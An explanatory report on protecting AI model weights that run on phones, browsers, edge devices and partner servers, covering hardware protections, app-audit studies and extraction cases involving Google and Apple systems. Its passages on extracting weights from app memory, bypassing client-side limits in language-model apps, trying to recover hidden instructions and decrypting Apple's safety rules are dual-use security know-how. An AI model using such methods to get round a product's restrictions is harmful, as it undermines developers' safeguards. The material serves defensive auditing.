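# Protecting AI model weights on devices, at the edge and with partners

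## What changes when model weights leave the developer's data centers

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. The weights and the model's architecture, which specifies how its layers connect, are enough to run it. Developers of the largest commercial models usually keep the weights in data centers, where users send questions over the network and receive only the answers. But many models now run on phones and laptops, in web browsers, in cars and drones, in a partner company's cloud or on a customer's own servers. A local model answers faster, works without a connection and lets people keep their data on their own machine. It also puts the weights on hardware that the developer does not control, and that hardware sometimes belongs to the person the developer wants to keep them from.

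Most of what a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. RAND (2024), the American research institute, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing those weights would also require the data and methods used in training, but someone who copies them needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). On a phone, the copy includes the architecture. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses for AI on mobile devices, describes the model file in an app as containing both the structure and the trained weights. RAND expected the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes, to make a theft easier to notice or stop, but a model that fits on a phone is too small to have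 that protection.

A copy is also permanent. A company that loses a password can change it, but changing the developer's own weights does nothing to the thief's. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, point out that a developer can cut a compromised device off from future updates and keys and still cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted. This had already happened to a leading model once by 2024, and perhaps twice, by RAND's count; it cites press reports about leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The developer in such a case still has the model. What it has lost is any say over who runs it and with what safeguards. (Where a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, guarding a particular copy is pointless, so the problem concerns closed models.)

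### Stored, loaded, computing

A deployed model passes through three states. It is stored when it is a file on a disk or a flash chip. It is loaded when software has read that file into working memory. It is computing when a processor, or an accelerator such as a graphics chip, takes the weights from memory and multiplies them with the user's input. Security engineers more often speak of data at rest, in transit and in use, and both a loaded model and a computing model count as data in use. In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, calls the protection of data in use "the new frontier", since encryption of data at rest and in transit was already common.

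Encryption works well on the stored file, which is noise to anyone without the key (though plenty of apps ship the file with no encryption at all). It stops working at the next step, and the arithmetic shows why. A simple layer of a neural network computes

y = Wx + b

where x is the input, W is a table of weights and b is a further list of weights. To get each number in y, the chip multiplies every entry in one row of W by the matching entry in x and adds up the results. It needs the actual values. Ordinary encryption deliberately destroys any arithmetic relation between a number and its encrypted form, so the same multiplication on an encrypted W gives garbage. Some component of the machine therefore has to hold W in usable form for as long as the model runs.

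Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) write in *SoK*, a review of model extraction from devices, that however many times a developer encrypts a model, an app needs a readable copy in memory to use it. Attackers count on this. Film and music companies faced the same problem earlier with digital rights management (DRM), software meant to stop buyers from copying what they play. Princeton CITP's *Why Unbreakable Codes Don't Make Unbreakable DRM* compares encryption to an armored truck that protects money in transit but leaves it exposed at both ends.

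Homomorphic encryption is the one exception, because it allows a computer to calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but the Confidential Computing Consortium rated it low on both speed and the amount of data it can handle. A developer who cannot accept those limits has to decide where in the machine the readable weights will appear and who can see them there.

### Three hardware protections

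A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory and code the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or change. The ordinary operating system, apps and accelerators outside it make up the normal world. On Android phones the TEE is usually TrustZone, a mode of Arm processors. Within limits, a TEE can hold weights in readable form while hiding them from the device's owner. Edge devices have little secure memory, so most designs put only part of a model inside. The Consortium describes the goal as making an attack by the machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable". It acknowledges that states and some universities judge viability differently, and it leaves long or invasive physical attacks on the chip out of scope. Protection on phones can be weaker still. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for running language models inside TrustZone,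 excludes physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not enforce memory encryption.

A hardware-bound key is a cryptographic key that a particular chip can use but, by design, never reveals. On Android, according to the Android Open Source Project, the key-storage service holds each key as an encrypted package that it can neither open nor use, and a small program in a secure part of the chip does the work that needs the key. Willden (2017), writing for Google in *Keystore Key Attestation*, says that on devices with such hardware, even an attacker who has taken over the core of the operating system cannot leak the key. A model file encrypted to a hardware-bound key cannot be decrypted on another machine. The right machine will still decrypt it, though, and if the decrypted model ends up in the normal world, outside the secure part of the chip, keeping the key secret no longer protects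 the model much.

Attestation is a statement, signed by a device's hardware, of exactly which software the device is running. In the Consortium's account, a remote checker opens a secure connection to the device and sends it a fresh challenge. The device passes the challenge to its trusted hardware, which gathers evidence about the software and signs the evidence and challenge together. The checker verifies the signature, compares the evidence with a list of approved states and confirms that the response contains its challenge, which rules out a replay of an old response. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives model protection as one of the standard uses. The manufacturer releases the model, or the key to it, only after the device passes, and the attacker in this case may be the customer. A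 pass covers only the device's state at the time of the check and does not guarantee that the device will stay in that state.

### Extraction and imitation

Extraction means copying some or all of a model's weights from where they are stored or run. Imitation by queries means training a new model on another model's answers, without access to its weights. Either can let a rival run a model very similar to the original, and people often call both "model stealing", but they need different defenses.

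Nayan and colleagues illustrate the difference between extracting a model's weights and copying its behavior with a medical app that diagnoses skin cancer and diabetes on an Android phone. Alice, the attacker, unpacks the app to get the model file, but Bob, the developer, has encrypted it. She then runs the app and searches the phone's memory, but Bob has confined the model to a trusted execution environment (TEE). Next she watches the traffic between the TEE and the rest of the phone, but Bob has scrambled its patterns. Finally, she stops trying to extract the weights and instead feeds the app inputs of her choosing and trains a student model on its answers. Bob's first three defenses don't prevent this, so he needs a fourth that makes the answers misleading to train on. Because the app runs on Alice's own phone, no company server counts her queries.

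Oesch and colleagues divide the attacker's results more finely into copying a locked model, recovering working weights, and continuing to query the device. Tying the model to one chip may make a locked copy useless without preventing the other two. Some attacks also combine methods. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) considers a device owner who records the disguised weights that pass through the normal world, compares them with the public model from which the developer started, and adds a little task data collected by querying the device, typically under 1% of the original training set. The owner aims to reconstruct a surrogate model that performs about as well as the protected one. A claim that a product "prevents model theft" therefore means little unless its maker specifies which of these outcomes it prevents.

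### Four settings outside the data center

How exposed the weights are depends a good deal on whose machine they are on.

| Setting | Who owns the machine | Who can touch it | Who can update it | Likely attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer device: phone, laptop, browser | The user | The user, for as long as they like | The developer, if the user goes online and accepts | Curious owners, rival firms, criminal groups |
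| Capturable machine: car, robot, drone, weapon | A buyer, a fleet operator or an army | The operator, then whoever steals or captures it | The maker or operator, when it has a connection | Rival firms, criminal groups, states |
| Partner's cloud | The cloud provider | The provider's staff and contractors | The provider for the host system, the developer for the model | Insiders, criminal groups, states |
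| Customer's own servers | The customer | The customer's administrators | The customer, with releases from the developer | Curious administrators, rival firms, criminal groups, states |

On a consumer device, the main attacker to plan for is the owner. Huang and colleagues consider attacks practical when people run an app on their own specially prepared phone, and much harder when they target someone else's phone in use. Designers of protections now assume a powerful attacker. *Amulet* (2025), a scheme for running models partly inside a TEE, assumes the attacker controls the operating system, the graphics chip and all memory outside the TEE. *LoREnc* (2026), which encrypts parts of a model's weights, assumes the user can readily inspect the device's memory.

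A device that an adversary could capture faces better-equipped attackers. Oesch and colleagues distinguish an attacker who has the device and can read its storage and measure its power use from a laboratory that can also open the chip's package and probe the circuits. The device may also go for long periods without updates. Remote shutdown is a poor substitute for them, because disabling an uncompromised drone by mistake can do as much harm as an attack.

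In a partner's cloud, the machines are physically secured, but the partner controls access to them. A white paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) lists what a tenant of an ordinary public cloud has to trust: the hardware, its firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a server among tenants) and the provider's system for assigning work to machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to shorten that list to the hardware and the protected program, and a developer can withhold its keys until a server passes attestation.

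A customer's own servers may resemble the developer's, but the customer decides when to install updates and what the developer is allowed to see. If the site is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, the developer may see nothing. According to the summary in Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence*, RAND's analysis treats such installations as a separate environment to protect, alongside training, research, internal use and public online services.

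The attackers differ in both means and motive. A curious owner may only want to see whether the weights can be extracted. A rival firm can buy the product openly and assign engineers to the task, while a criminal group may want something to sell or misuse. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced states. RAND warns against overly precise estimates of what an attack costs a state, since states reuse tools they have already paid for. It adds that companies have a significantly harder time defending themselves in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets, which matters when a developer chooses where its partners and customers may host a model.

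### One broken device is enough

Schneier (2006), in *My Data, Your Machine*, compares a safe in your own basement with a safe that you hand to someone you distrust, who can move it, use any tool on it and take as long as they like. Worse, in Schneier's view, breaks in such systems are usually "class breaks", in which one expert finds and packages a method that everyone else with the same device can use. The security therefore has to hold against the best attacker rather than just the average one.

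If every copy of an app decrypts to the same weights, the first person to extract them can publish the file, and nobody else has to break into a phone to get them. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, made this argument about music and films. It starts from the assumption that any widely distributed object will reach some fraction of users in a form they can copy.

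A short calculation shows how numbers work against the developer. Suppose a million people own a device and each, independently, has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting the weights. One owner fails with probability 1 − 0.000001. All of them fail with that probability multiplied by itself a million times, which comes to about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

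With ten million owners, the total risk passes 99.99%. To keep it at 1% among a million owners, the developer would have to limit each owner's chance to about one in a hundred million.

Owners differ in skill, which makes a leak more likely for the same average chance of success. If one laboratory is certain to extract the weights and 999,999 other owners have no chance, the average is still one in a million, but the weights are sure to get out. Shared causes can make a leak less likely. If every attempt depends on the same undiscovered flaw, all the owners succeed or fail together, and the chance that any of them succeeds can be far below 63%. This is little reassurance, because a developer rarely knows whether such a flaw exists, and once someone finds it, every device is vulnerable.

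If every device holds the same model weights, an attacker needs to extract them from only one, even if each device has its own key. *Cryptogram*, a 2002 mailing-list post, made this objection to Palladium, Microsoft's planned system of protected storage on personal computers. It argued that if every machine's vault holds the same song, then once someone extracts the song from one vault, the record company gains nothing from the other machines' keys staying secret.

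When every device runs the same model, an attacker who opens one device can read the weights and internal computations of the model on all of them (white-box access). The attacker can then design inputs that fool the model on every device. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each user a differently altered variant of the model, which cut the success of such attacks by 49% on average. The method doesn't prevent theft, because a thief who wants a working model needs only one variant.

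The argument is weaker when there are few copies. Biddle and colleagues limited it to mass distribution among thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and excluded military and industrial secrets. If ten partner sites each have an independent 1% chance of losing the weights, the chance that at least one does is just under 10%. That is still a high risk for a valuable model, but the developer knows all ten partners, can inspect their sites and can hold them to a contract.

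## Checking how well mobile apps protect the models inside them

Anyone can download a popular app and look inside it, so researchers have measured what share of the models in apps are open to copying. Their estimates range from about a third to nearly all. Much of the spread comes from what each study counts as protection, and some probably comes from which app stores the researchers sampled.

### From a package to readable weights

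An auditor first unpacks the app's package, the compressed archive that an app store sends to a phone. The auditor then looks for a machine learning framework, the software library that runs a model (Google's TensorFlow Lite is a common one). Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, built an early tool of this kind and ran it on 16,500 popular Android apps. Nayan and colleagues report that the tool extracted 211 models, and that developers had obfuscated 39.2% of them and encrypted 19.2%.

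Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, developed a fuller method, which later studies reuse or adapt. Their program searches an app's compiled libraries for keywords such as "tensorflow" or "lstm" (a type of neural network), then picks out likely model files by name and folder. Names alone are a poor guide, since 24 of the 100 apps the researchers checked by hand followed no clear naming convention. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, tried the program on 304 apps that they had checked by hand. It wrongly flagged 13.8% of those without machine learning, partly because the keyword "rnn" (recurrent neural network) also occurs inside "PatternNode".

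Next, the auditor tests whether each file is encrypted, usually by measuring its entropy, which is a measure of how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i, the entropy is

H = −(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₂₅₅ log₂ p₂₅₅).

A file with only two values, equally common, scores 1. A file in which all 256 values are equally common scores 8, the maximum. Well-encrypted files score very close to 8 because their contents look random. Sun and colleagues found that unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. They set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, after removing compressed files, which also score high. Very small encrypted files can score below that threshold because some values turn up more often than others by chance. An 8-kilobyte file of perfectly random bytes scores only about 7.98 on average.

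A low score shows that a file is not encrypted, but an ordinary program may still be unable to open it because many developers store models in custom formats. Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection, reasoning that obfuscation can hide how a model works without stopping anyone from reusing it.

If a model is encrypted, the auditor also installs the app on a phone they control, uses the feature that needs the model, and searches the app's memory for a decrypted copy. Sun and colleagues checked each suspected copy by opening it with a public model reader and comparing its size with that of the encrypted file.

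### How many models anyone can read

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not protect their models at all. The stores differed a great deal: 66% of the machine learning apps on 360 Mobile Assistant encrypted their models, against 26% on Google Play. The overall figure mostly describes China, because the two Chinese stores supplied 1,290 of the 1,468 apps. Counting files instead of apps makes things look worse, with 4,254 of 6,522 models unprotected, or 65%. (The paper prints 77%, which does not match its own counts.)

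Nayan and colleagues ran the same program on about 210,000 Android packages dated from 2020 to 2023. It found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. Anyone could read 48.8% of all the models and 33.8% of the distinct ones, and the share rose over the period. The packages came from several stores, which may be why these figures are lower than those from Google Play alone.

*DeMistify* shows most clearly how the definition of protection affects the results. Ren and colleagues started from 427,471 of the top free apps on Google Play as of September 2021 and confirmed by hand that 1,511 offered working on-device machine learning. Those apps contained 15,435 models, of which 61% were in plain form, 37% in a custom format and 2% encrypted. Ren and colleagues count a custom format as protection, which leaves 61% of the models unprotected. The figure would be 98% under Sun and colleagues' standard,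 which does not count a custom format as protection.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more recent numbers in *THEMIS*, which describes a system for putting ownership marks into models that developers have already released. They crawled 63,121 Google Play apps in categories where computer vision is useful and found 403 with TensorFlow Lite models. Of the 1,366 models, 21 were encrypted and 1,345 (98.5%) were readable. That percentage probably overstates the problem, because the researchers looked for files with standard TensorFlow Lite names and would have missed models whose name or format had been disguised. Still, the result suggests that developers who ship a model in the standard format rarely encrypt it.

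### What happens when the app runs

Sun and colleagues' best-known figure, that models could be extracted from 66% of protected apps, is based on a small number of apps. They selected 82 of 866 apps with encrypted models, partly at random and partly for the popularity of their models. They managed to trigger the machine learning feature in 29 and extracted a model from 18, which is 62% (the paper's 66% appears to be a mistake). They allowed two hours per app and gave priority to apps that looked easy, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all protected apps that would leak. However, they kept their tool deliberately simple, and a more determined attacker would have extracted more models from the same apps.

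Because many apps license the same models, those 18 extractions affected 347 apps. Extra encryption did not help much. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive again, but the researchers still found the models unencrypted in memory. In 12 of the 15 apps that the paper describes in detail, they extracted the model just as the app was releasing the memory that held it, because the app had not first wiped the decrypted copy.

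Later attempts with the same technique had mixed results. *THEMIS* reports that it recovered 7 of the 21 encrypted models, while an extended version, which also traced how the app passed data to its model, recovered 19. Nayan and colleagues tried the original tool on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, useful ones. Some apps resisted the monitoring software. In others, the researchers could not reach the relevant feature because the app required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. Someone with the required number or account would not have been blocked, so a failed extraction in these studies is weak evidence that a model is safe.

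Ren and colleagues instead used the models inside the apps without extracting them. Their tool, *DeMistify*, finds the functions through which an app calls its own model, then calls them with inputs of the attacker's choosing. The app's license check does not prevent this, because the app itself is still running the model. The method worked in 1,250 of the 1,511 apps (82.7%), including 978 whose models were encrypted or in a custom format. The study measured whether the models could be used, which did not require readable weights, although people sometimes cite it as showing that 83% of apps leak their models. Among the outcomes that Oesch and colleagues distinguish, this is continued querying of the device. It matters even to a developer who has encrypted everything, because it gives an attacker the unlimited queries needed to imitate the model.

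### iPhones, language models and newer apps

Nearly all of these numbers describe Android, where researchers can get app files more easily. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, examined 1,883 models from iPhone apps and compared 334 apps with their Android versions. Of the Android versions, 125 used entirely different models and only 22 used exactly the same set. But 332 of the iPhone models had a match on Android, and in 62 of those pairs the structure and weights were identical and only the file format differed. If a developer encrypts such a model on the iPhone but leaves the Android copy unprotected, an attacker can still take the same weights from the Android app.

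Language models are a larger gap in these studies. The models that Sun and colleagues extracted and described ranged from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes, and most of those in *THEMIS* were under 30 megabytes. A language model for a phone usually takes hundreds of megabytes or more, so the app may well download it after installation, and a scan of the package will then miss it. Sun and colleagues had already found 109 apps that contained a machine learning library but no model.

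In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) studied language models in Android apps, mostly models that run on servers. In 127 of 181 apps they got around at least one restriction, such as a cap on free questions or a ban on certain topics. Usually the app enforced a rule that the server did not check. Of the 68 apps that limited question length, 63 did so only in the on-screen text box. An attacker gets free use of the model at the developer's expense and can collect its answers to imitate it, but does not get the weights. The researchers also tried to recover some apps' hidden instructions. Only two of those apps ran the language model on the phone, and the attempt failed on both.

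The evidence is also getting old. In the 2026 survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, the newest study that extracts models from large numbers of apps is *DeMistify*, whose sample dates from 2021. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) also found readable weights, but it covers models that ship with Apple's operating systems, not with apps. How well current apps protect the language models they bundle or download is therefore largely unmeasured. The older results give reason to suspect weak protection, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is now.

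### Why developers leave models open

There is little direct evidence about why vendors leave models unprotected. Sun and colleagues wrote to 12 large vendors whose apps had leaked models, and five replied. Among the four with unencrypted models, one had not known that the models could leak, and another had not understood the possible consequences of a leak. The other two said they lacked a practical way to protect their models. One was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely. The other assumed that malicious users might eventually get some model data but would not be able to make practical use of it.

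Developers seem much more likely to encrypt their models when it is convenient. More than 79% of the apps that used the framework of SenseTime, a Chinese company that licenses face recognition models, had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of apps using TensorFlow. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the encryption features available for some frameworks. SenseTime also sells its models, so it has more to lose than a developer who adds a photo filter to a free app. Other developers have few tools to choose from. Nayan and colleagues point out that most of the available protections work only with one vendor's products, and that the few from researchers concentrate on TensorFlow, which accounted for about 7% of the models they collected.

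Speed is a better reason to forgo a trusted execution environment (TEE) than to forgo encryption. Over half of the machine learning apps in Sun and colleagues' sample used the phone's graphics chip, which a program inside a TEE cannot easily reach, so moving the whole model into the TEE would slow these apps down. Encrypting the model file slows an app far less. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds. Managing the keys takes the developer more work than the encryption itself.

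According to *THEMIS*, a developer usually trains a model from scratch, adapts a public one or uses a public one unchanged. If the model is public and unchanged, there is nothing to protect, because anybody can download the same weights from the original source. If the developer adapted a public model, their own contribution is the difference between the adapted weights and the public ones, which may or may not be worth much. The surveys count a readable file as unprotected in all three cases, so their percentages overstate how often a developer has exposed something valuable, and none of the studies shows by how much.

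### Trying out the published defenses

Developers who want more than file encryption can find plenty of research. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that about half of the proposed defenses dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attacks. Nayan and colleagues examined how much of such research other people could use. They looked for each project's code, asked the researchers for it if necessary, and gave two graduate students up to a week to reproduce each paper's results.

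All seven of the defenses they list for model files inside apps passed this test, and the software industry maintains six of them. They also list 13 defenses that protect a model in memory or hide the data moving between parts of a device, but reproduced only five. Six had no public code, and two had code the students could not get to work. Missing components, dead links and outdated hardware were common obstacles across the projects.

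Reproducing a paper's results was also easier than protecting a real app. ShadowNet keeps some layers of a model in a TEE and sends the rest, in disguised form, to the graphics chip. The students got it to work on the paper's own test models using a simulated TEE, but could not test it on any of the models they had collected from apps. To use it, a developer would have to prepare the model, choose a disguise, split the layers, generate the weights for the secure part and write two new programs. Two defenses against imitation, which deliberately distort some of a model's answers, performed well on standard test models but failed to load the models from real apps.

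In 2024, the protection a developer could adopt without much trouble was file encryption, which no longer protects the model once the app loads it. A company with its own engineers could get further than two students did in a week, and newer designs may be easier to use.

### An audit of one's own app

A developer can run a better audit than any of these researchers because the developer has the original weights, a working account and a list of where each model loads. The audit should cover the app as users receive it from each store and any model files the app downloads later. It begins with an inventory that separates unmodified public models from those the company has adapted or trained itself. The public models need no secrecy, and leaving them out saves a lot of work.

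| Check | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Open each model file with the framework's ordinary reader | The file opens | Anyone who downloads the app has the weights |
| Measure the entropy of files that do not open | Well below 8 | The file is in a custom format or obfuscated, and the secret lasts until somebody works out the format |
| | Close to 8 | The file is encrypted or compressed; only encryption keeps it secret |
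| Look in the package for decryption keys and license files | The app contains them | An attacker can decrypt the model without running the app, or use the license in another product |
| Search the running app's memory for known weights | They appear while the model is in use | The phone's owner can copy the model despite the encryption |
| | They remain after the feature closes | The app keeps a readable copy for longer than it needs to, which is cheap to fix |
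| Call the model through the app's own functions, with new inputs | It answers | An attacker can collect unlimited answers for imitation |
| Send requests to any server model without using the app | The server ignores the app's limits | Outsiders can use the model at the developer's expense |

The memory search is easier for the developer than for an attacker, who has to guess what a model looks like. The developer can search for a short run of numbers from the original weights. If the search finds nothing, the weights may still be in memory, because some frameworks rearrange or convert them on loading, and an accelerator may hold them in memory that the search does not cover. The developer can check for this by running the same search on a test version of the app with an unencrypted model. If that also finds nothing, the search can't detect the weights, and its failure to find them in the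 real app is not evidence that they are protected.

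## What has been extracted from phones, computers and browsers

Most of the developers in these surveys control only their own app. Google, Apple and Microsoft write the operating system or browser that runs the model, so they also decide where the weights are stored, which programs can call the model and how updates arrive. They also ship the general-purpose language models that the app surveys mostly missed. Outsiders have still obtained weights, instructions or unintended access from Google's and Apple's systems, in two cases before the product had left testing.

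### Reading, running and restoring a model

When someone announces that they have "extracted" a model, they may mean that they can open the model file and see its layers and weights, that they can run the model outside the product it came with, or that they have the full-precision original from before the developer compressed it to fit the device. A readable file does not always run, and a copy that runs is usually still the compressed version.

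SafetyCore is an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024. Its image classifier detects nudity and other sensitive content, and Google Messages uses the result to blur pictures. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found the classifier among the files that the service had downloaded to a Pixel 6 phone. It was an unencrypted TensorFlow Lite file. They converted it to PyTorch, a framework popular with researchers, and ran it there.

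The weights in the file were 8-bit whole numbers. Developers typically train a model with 32-bit numbers and then round them, a step called quantization, so that the model takes up less memory and runs faster. A common method stores each weight w as

q = round(w / s + z)

where s is the step size and z is an offset. Values of q that fall outside the allowed range move to the nearest end of it. Anyone with the file also has s and z, and can reverse the calculation:

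w ≈ s × (q − z).

Suppose s is 0.01 and z is 0. A weight of 0.2537 becomes 25 in the file and comes back as 0.25. Every weight between about 0.245 and 0.255 also becomes 25, so nobody can tell from the file what the original weight was.

The loss hardly mattered for SafetyCore. Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant differences between the compressed model and the 32-bit version they rebuilt from it. The extracted model is enough for someone who only wants to use it, but the original uncompressed model would be more useful to someone who wanted to continue training it or compress it differently.

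Language models for phones are often compressed much more heavily. Apple (2025) describes a device model of about 3 billion parameters with most weights cut to 2 bits, which leaves four possible values (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5), each multiplied by a scale. With a scale of 0.1, weights of 0.11 and 0.2537 both become 0.15. Apple simulated this rounding during training so that the model could adjust to it, then added small adapters to recover some of the lost quality. A thief who copied the base weights without the adapters would have a worse model than the product's.

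Some developers ship full-precision weights. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* identified 281 weight files in Apple's systems that seem to hold plain 32-bit numbers, although the researchers consider 43 of them doubtful because the sampled values did not vary. The 281 files total less than 400 megabytes, so these are small models for narrow tasks. Anyone who can read a file of plain 32-bit weights can get them at full precision.

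### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Gemini Nano is Google's language model for phones and computers. In 2024 someone copied it from Chrome Canary, the browser's early test version, and posted it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The only direct evidence is the Hugging Face repository, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. The uploader describes a file called weights.bin in the browser's data folder, apparently in TensorFlow Lite format, and explains how to run it on a web page with free Google software. Encryption does not seem to have been an obstacle. Under "License", the uploader disclaims ownership of any of the material.

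Later evidence makes the claim credible. Google has since confirmed that a Chrome file with the same name is Gemini Nano, and 2026 instructions for deleting that file point to a folder with the same name as the one in the repository. This does not prove that the posted copy is genuine or complete. If it is both, outsiders could read the model and run it outside Chrome within months of its arrival in the browser, though they had only the compressed version.

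Running a copy became easier in September 2025, when Google released LiteRT-LM, the engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome, as open-source software. Chen and Iyengar (2025) explain in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* that several features share one base model and specialize it with adapters, because a device has no room for a separate language model for each feature. They say the engine reaches hundreds of millions of devices across browsers, Chromebooks and watches. Now that the engine is public, only the weights and adapters are left to protect.

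Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano drew wide attention only in May 2026, after users noticed a file of several gigabytes that they did not remember asking for and rumors spread that it was spyware. In Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Google said that the file was Gemini Nano, that Chrome had offered it since 2024, and that it powered scam detection and tools for web developers without sending users' data to the cloud. Google added that Chrome removes the model when a device runs low on resources, and that a switch to turn it off had been rolling out since February. Two days later, Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) put the file at about 4 gigabytes and reported that many users still had no switch. The argument was about disk space and consent, and Google's statement did not address whether outsiders could read the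 weights.

Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), last updated in November 2026, explains how the file gets onto a computer. Chrome downloads the model when code first calls a built-in AI feature that needs it, so a website can trigger the download without the user asking for a model. The browser tests the graphics chip to choose a version with, for example, 4 billion or 2 billion parameters. Some machines with weaker graphics run the model on the main processor, and machines that do not meet the requirements get no model.

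Chrome checks for a new version of the model each time it starts. Every update is a complete file, because the weights can change so much that computing and applying the differences would be slow. The browser checks for new adapters daily and downloads them only for features that need them, such as proofreading. A new base model always needs new adapters. An attacker who copies the base model may have to trigger other features to collect their adapters, and has to match each adapter to the right version of the base model.

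Chrome deletes the model if disk space runs low, if a company's policy disables it or if the user has not met other eligibility conditions for 30 days. Deleting or updating the model does not affect copies that somebody has already moved elsewhere, except that an update can make them less attractive by giving legitimate users a better model.

### Gemini Nano on Android phones

On Android, a system service called AICore holds the model. An app sends the service a request and gets an answer back, so the app's package contains no model. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore is closed to most other software on the phone, and Google can change the list of exceptions only through a full system update. AICore has no direct internet access, so it downloads models through a separate open-source component, Private Compute Services.

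Google presents these rules as protection for users' data, and none of them encrypts the weights. They still make the model harder to extract than it was from Chrome's data folder. An ordinary app cannot access the model directly, and a survey of app packages would not find it. The phone's owner would probably need root access, which is full control of the operating system. Luciq, a software vendor that tested AICore, says Gemini Nano is unavailable on rooted phones, but this helps only if the phone detects the root access. Luciq also lists a daily limit on calls to the model, which would slow down anyone collecting its answers to imitate it.

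The French consultancy Resoneo says it decrypted 274 configuration files from an experimental version of the AICore app, though its own account is the only evidence. Resoneo's *Tomorrow's AI phone, seen from inside a Google APK*, published in May 2026, uses these files to identify 446 AI features and predict what phones would do in 2027. Such files can reveal a company's plans, but they contain no weights.

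### Apple Intelligence

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in June 2024. The first files came to light that August, when a Reddit user found readable instructions to the model among the system files of a test release. Willison (2024) points out that one of them was a polite request not to hallucinate. Wes Davis of The Verge also looked through the files. *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions*, a Pixel Envy post that quotes Davis and the Reddit user, leaves open whether these instructions produced the results users saw.

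Apple encrypted some of its safety rules. In June 2025, BlueFalconHD published a repository, *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*, with readable copies of the rules, a decryption script and information on retrieving the key. The repository is the only evidence for this case. If it is accurate, Apple's encryption failed because the device's owner could find the key. The rules are separate from the model, so having them does not give anyone its weights.

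There appears to be no public report of anyone recovering the weights of Apple's 3-billion-parameter language model in usable form. The file itself is not hard to find. In a forum post, *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence*, a Mac owner short of disk space lists a 1.5-gigabyte disk image named after the language model, along with model files of 1.3 and 1.4 gigabytes for the language and image models. Those sizes are about right for a complete compressed model. Trail of Bits' *Understanding Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* gives the compression of the 2024 version as 3.5 bits per weight. At 8 bits to the byte, 3 billion weights would take

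3 billion × 3.5 / 8 ≈ 1.3 gigabytes.

The whole model is probably on the disk. A forum post about deleting the model is not evidence that anyone can read it, and even a full extraction would yield only the compressed weights.

Apple also invites developers to use this model in their apps and to train adapters for it. Training an adapter normally involves running the base model repeatedly and measuring how its answers change. Anyone auditing Apple's exposure would therefore want to know what Apple gives developers to train adapters, as well as what is on the phone.

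Much more is known about Apple's smaller models, which do jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting battery use. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* describes three ways they reach a device. Some are part of the operating system and change only when it is updated. Others arrive separately so that Apple can compare variants, and the device downloads a third group on demand. The folder in the Mac owner's forum post belongs to the on-demand system, so Apple appears to deliver its language model that way.

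The researchers collected 1,137 model files and bundles, largely from system images that Apple distributes publicly, and found readable weights in 368. Apple compiles most of its models into a format with no public decompiler, so the team wrote software to convert them in order to run them. Of 855 compiled bundles, 155 then loaded and made predictions in Apple's standard desktop tools. Almost all the others lacked the intermediate code that the conversion needs, and a few converted models crashed the tools or failed to make predictions. The totals count copies from different devices, so the number of distinct models is smaller.

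Apple declined three reports from the team, saying the issues did not cross a security boundary. The reports covered a crash and two leaks of internal information, so Apple's answers do not show how it views people reading the weights. Outsiders had already extracted one of Apple's system models, the image-matching model NeuralHash, in 2021.

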